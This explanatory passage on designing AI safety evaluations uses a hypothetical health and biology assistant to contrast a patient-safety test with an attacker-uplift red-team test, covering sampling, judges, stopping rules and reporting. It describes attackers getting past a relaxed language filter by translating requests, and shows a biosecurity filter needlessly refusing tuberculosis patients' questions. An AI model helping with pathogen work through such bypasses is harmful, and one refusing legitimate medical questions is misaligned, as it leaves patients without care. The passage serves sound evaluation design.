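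Anthropic gives similar advice to researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. It asks for a clear definition of the construct, with the evidence behind it and any gaps, and for tests that count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. Counting both would also improve a test for dangerous biology, where a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

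### One assistant and two claims

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that answers patients' questions about their health and helps biologists plan experiments. It makes two claims:

- Patients: in ordinary use, no patient group gets an unsafe answer or a needless refusal in more than 3% of conversations.
- Attackers: a person with basic technical training and six months to spend cannot get substantially more help with making a pathogen from the assistant than from sources already available.

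The company could plan its tests as follows.

| Part of the plan | Patients | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Advice that could injure someone or delay treatment, or a refusal with no good reason | Correct, specific help with a step that usually stops people |
| What to test | The product as patients will get it, with every filter on | The model without safeguards, then the finished product under attack |
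| Sampling | Real questions from patients who agree to take part, with extra cases from small groups | The most effective methods that experts can find, on harmless tasks needing the same skills |
| Elicitation | None beyond what patients do themselves | Expert prompts, software tools, many tries and further training, as far as an attacker could manage them |
| Judges | Doctors, with members of the patient groups | Biologists with laboratory experience |
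| Result | Failure rate for each group, with a margin of error | Best performance found, with the effort it took |
| When to stop | At a sample size set in advance | At a confirmed success, or when the testers have spent what an attacker could and new methods no longer help |

If the true failure rate is 2%, testers would need about 750 conversations per group to measure it to within one percentage point. A random sample would need about 25,000 conversations to include that many from a group that makes up 3% of users, so the testers should recruit extra people from that group.

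Each test needs its own stopping rule. If the patient test ended at the first failure and the true failure rate were 2%, there would be an 18% chance of a failure within the first ten conversations, and the testers would then report a rate of 10% or more. The patient test therefore needs its full sample, even if early results look bad. In the attacker test, one confirmed success without safeguards shows that the model has the ability, and the testers can then check whether the safeguards hold. A fixed number of attempts would suit this test badly, because a team could use them all on methods that don't work and stop just before finding one that does.

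The samples can't be swapped either, for the same reasons as in the ChatSearch example. The company also has to avoid tuning the patient test with expert prompts, because a careful prompt might halve the error rate for testers without helping a hospital patient who types three misspelled words.

### What the two tests can share

The company can use the same procedure to define both concepts. For each, it writes down what counts, gives examples and borderline cases, and asks people outside the company what is missing. Patients may point out that a correct answer fails if they can't understand it, and biologists that a correct list of equipment is in any textbook and shouldn't count as help.

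The same procedure can also be used to check the judges in both tests. If a language model marks most of the answers, experts mark a random sample without seeing its verdicts, and the company reports how often the judge missed real failures and raised false alarms. For the patient test, the company needs to report these figures separately for each group. In the attacker test, a judge that fails to recognise a correct laboratory method could make a dangerous model look safe.

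Both tests can use the same report format, covering the claim, the definition, the exact version of the product, the settings, the people or methods sampled, the judges' errors and the untested cases. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also proposes reporting principles for every kind of evaluator. Some of the attacker report would have to stay secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a method the three are trying at Google DeepMind that might help. It uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of private models more trustworthy.

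### When a fix for one claim damages the other

Suppose the biologists find that the assistant gives real help with a pathogen, and the company adds a filter that blocks many detailed questions about infections. Patients ask about infections in 4% of conversations overall, but those being treated for tuberculosis do so in 20% of theirs. The filter wrongly blocks a quarter of these questions, and the assistant gives unsafe answers in 2% of the conversations that remain.

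| Measure | All patients | Tuberculosis patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before the filter | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Unsafe answers after the filter | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Needless refusals after the filter | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| All failures after the filter | 3.0% | 6.9% |

If the company counts only unsafe answers, the filter seems to have made the assistant slightly safer for tuberculosis patients. If refusals also count as failures, the failure rate for these patients more than triples, and the claim about patients is false. Even with this better definition of failure, the average for all patients would not have shown the problem, because it only just reaches the 3% limit.

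A fix for patients can also weaken the claim about attackers. If the filter blocks too many harmless questions in one language, the company may relax it for that language, and attackers can then use a translation program to ask in that language. Training the assistant on more material about infectious diseases could improve its advice to patients but also make it more useful to someone growing a microbe.

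A narrower filter may do better on both. It could allow questions about symptoms and treatment but block instructions for growing or altering a dangerous microbe. The company could also give approved biologists a separate version. Samwald and colleagues encourage such targeted methods, and accept that reducing biosecurity risks without losing biomedical benefits takes more technical effort. The approved version would need its own attacker test, since an approved user could be an attacker or have their password stolen by one.

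The company therefore has to repeat both tests on the same version after every important change. If it runs the patient test in March, adds the filter in April and runs the attacker test in May, it may have two good results, but they come from different versions. It should also set the two limits before it sees any results, and report the results separately, because a large improvement against attackers doesn't make 6.9% acceptable to someone with tuberculosis.

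Publishing the results creates another conflict. Patients in a small language group have a strong interest in knowing whether the filter works badly in their language. But if the problem is that it misses dangerous requests, attackers can use the same information to choose a language. The company could publish each group's rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals, and share the rates of missed attacks only with the AI Office and outside evaluators until it fixes the filter.
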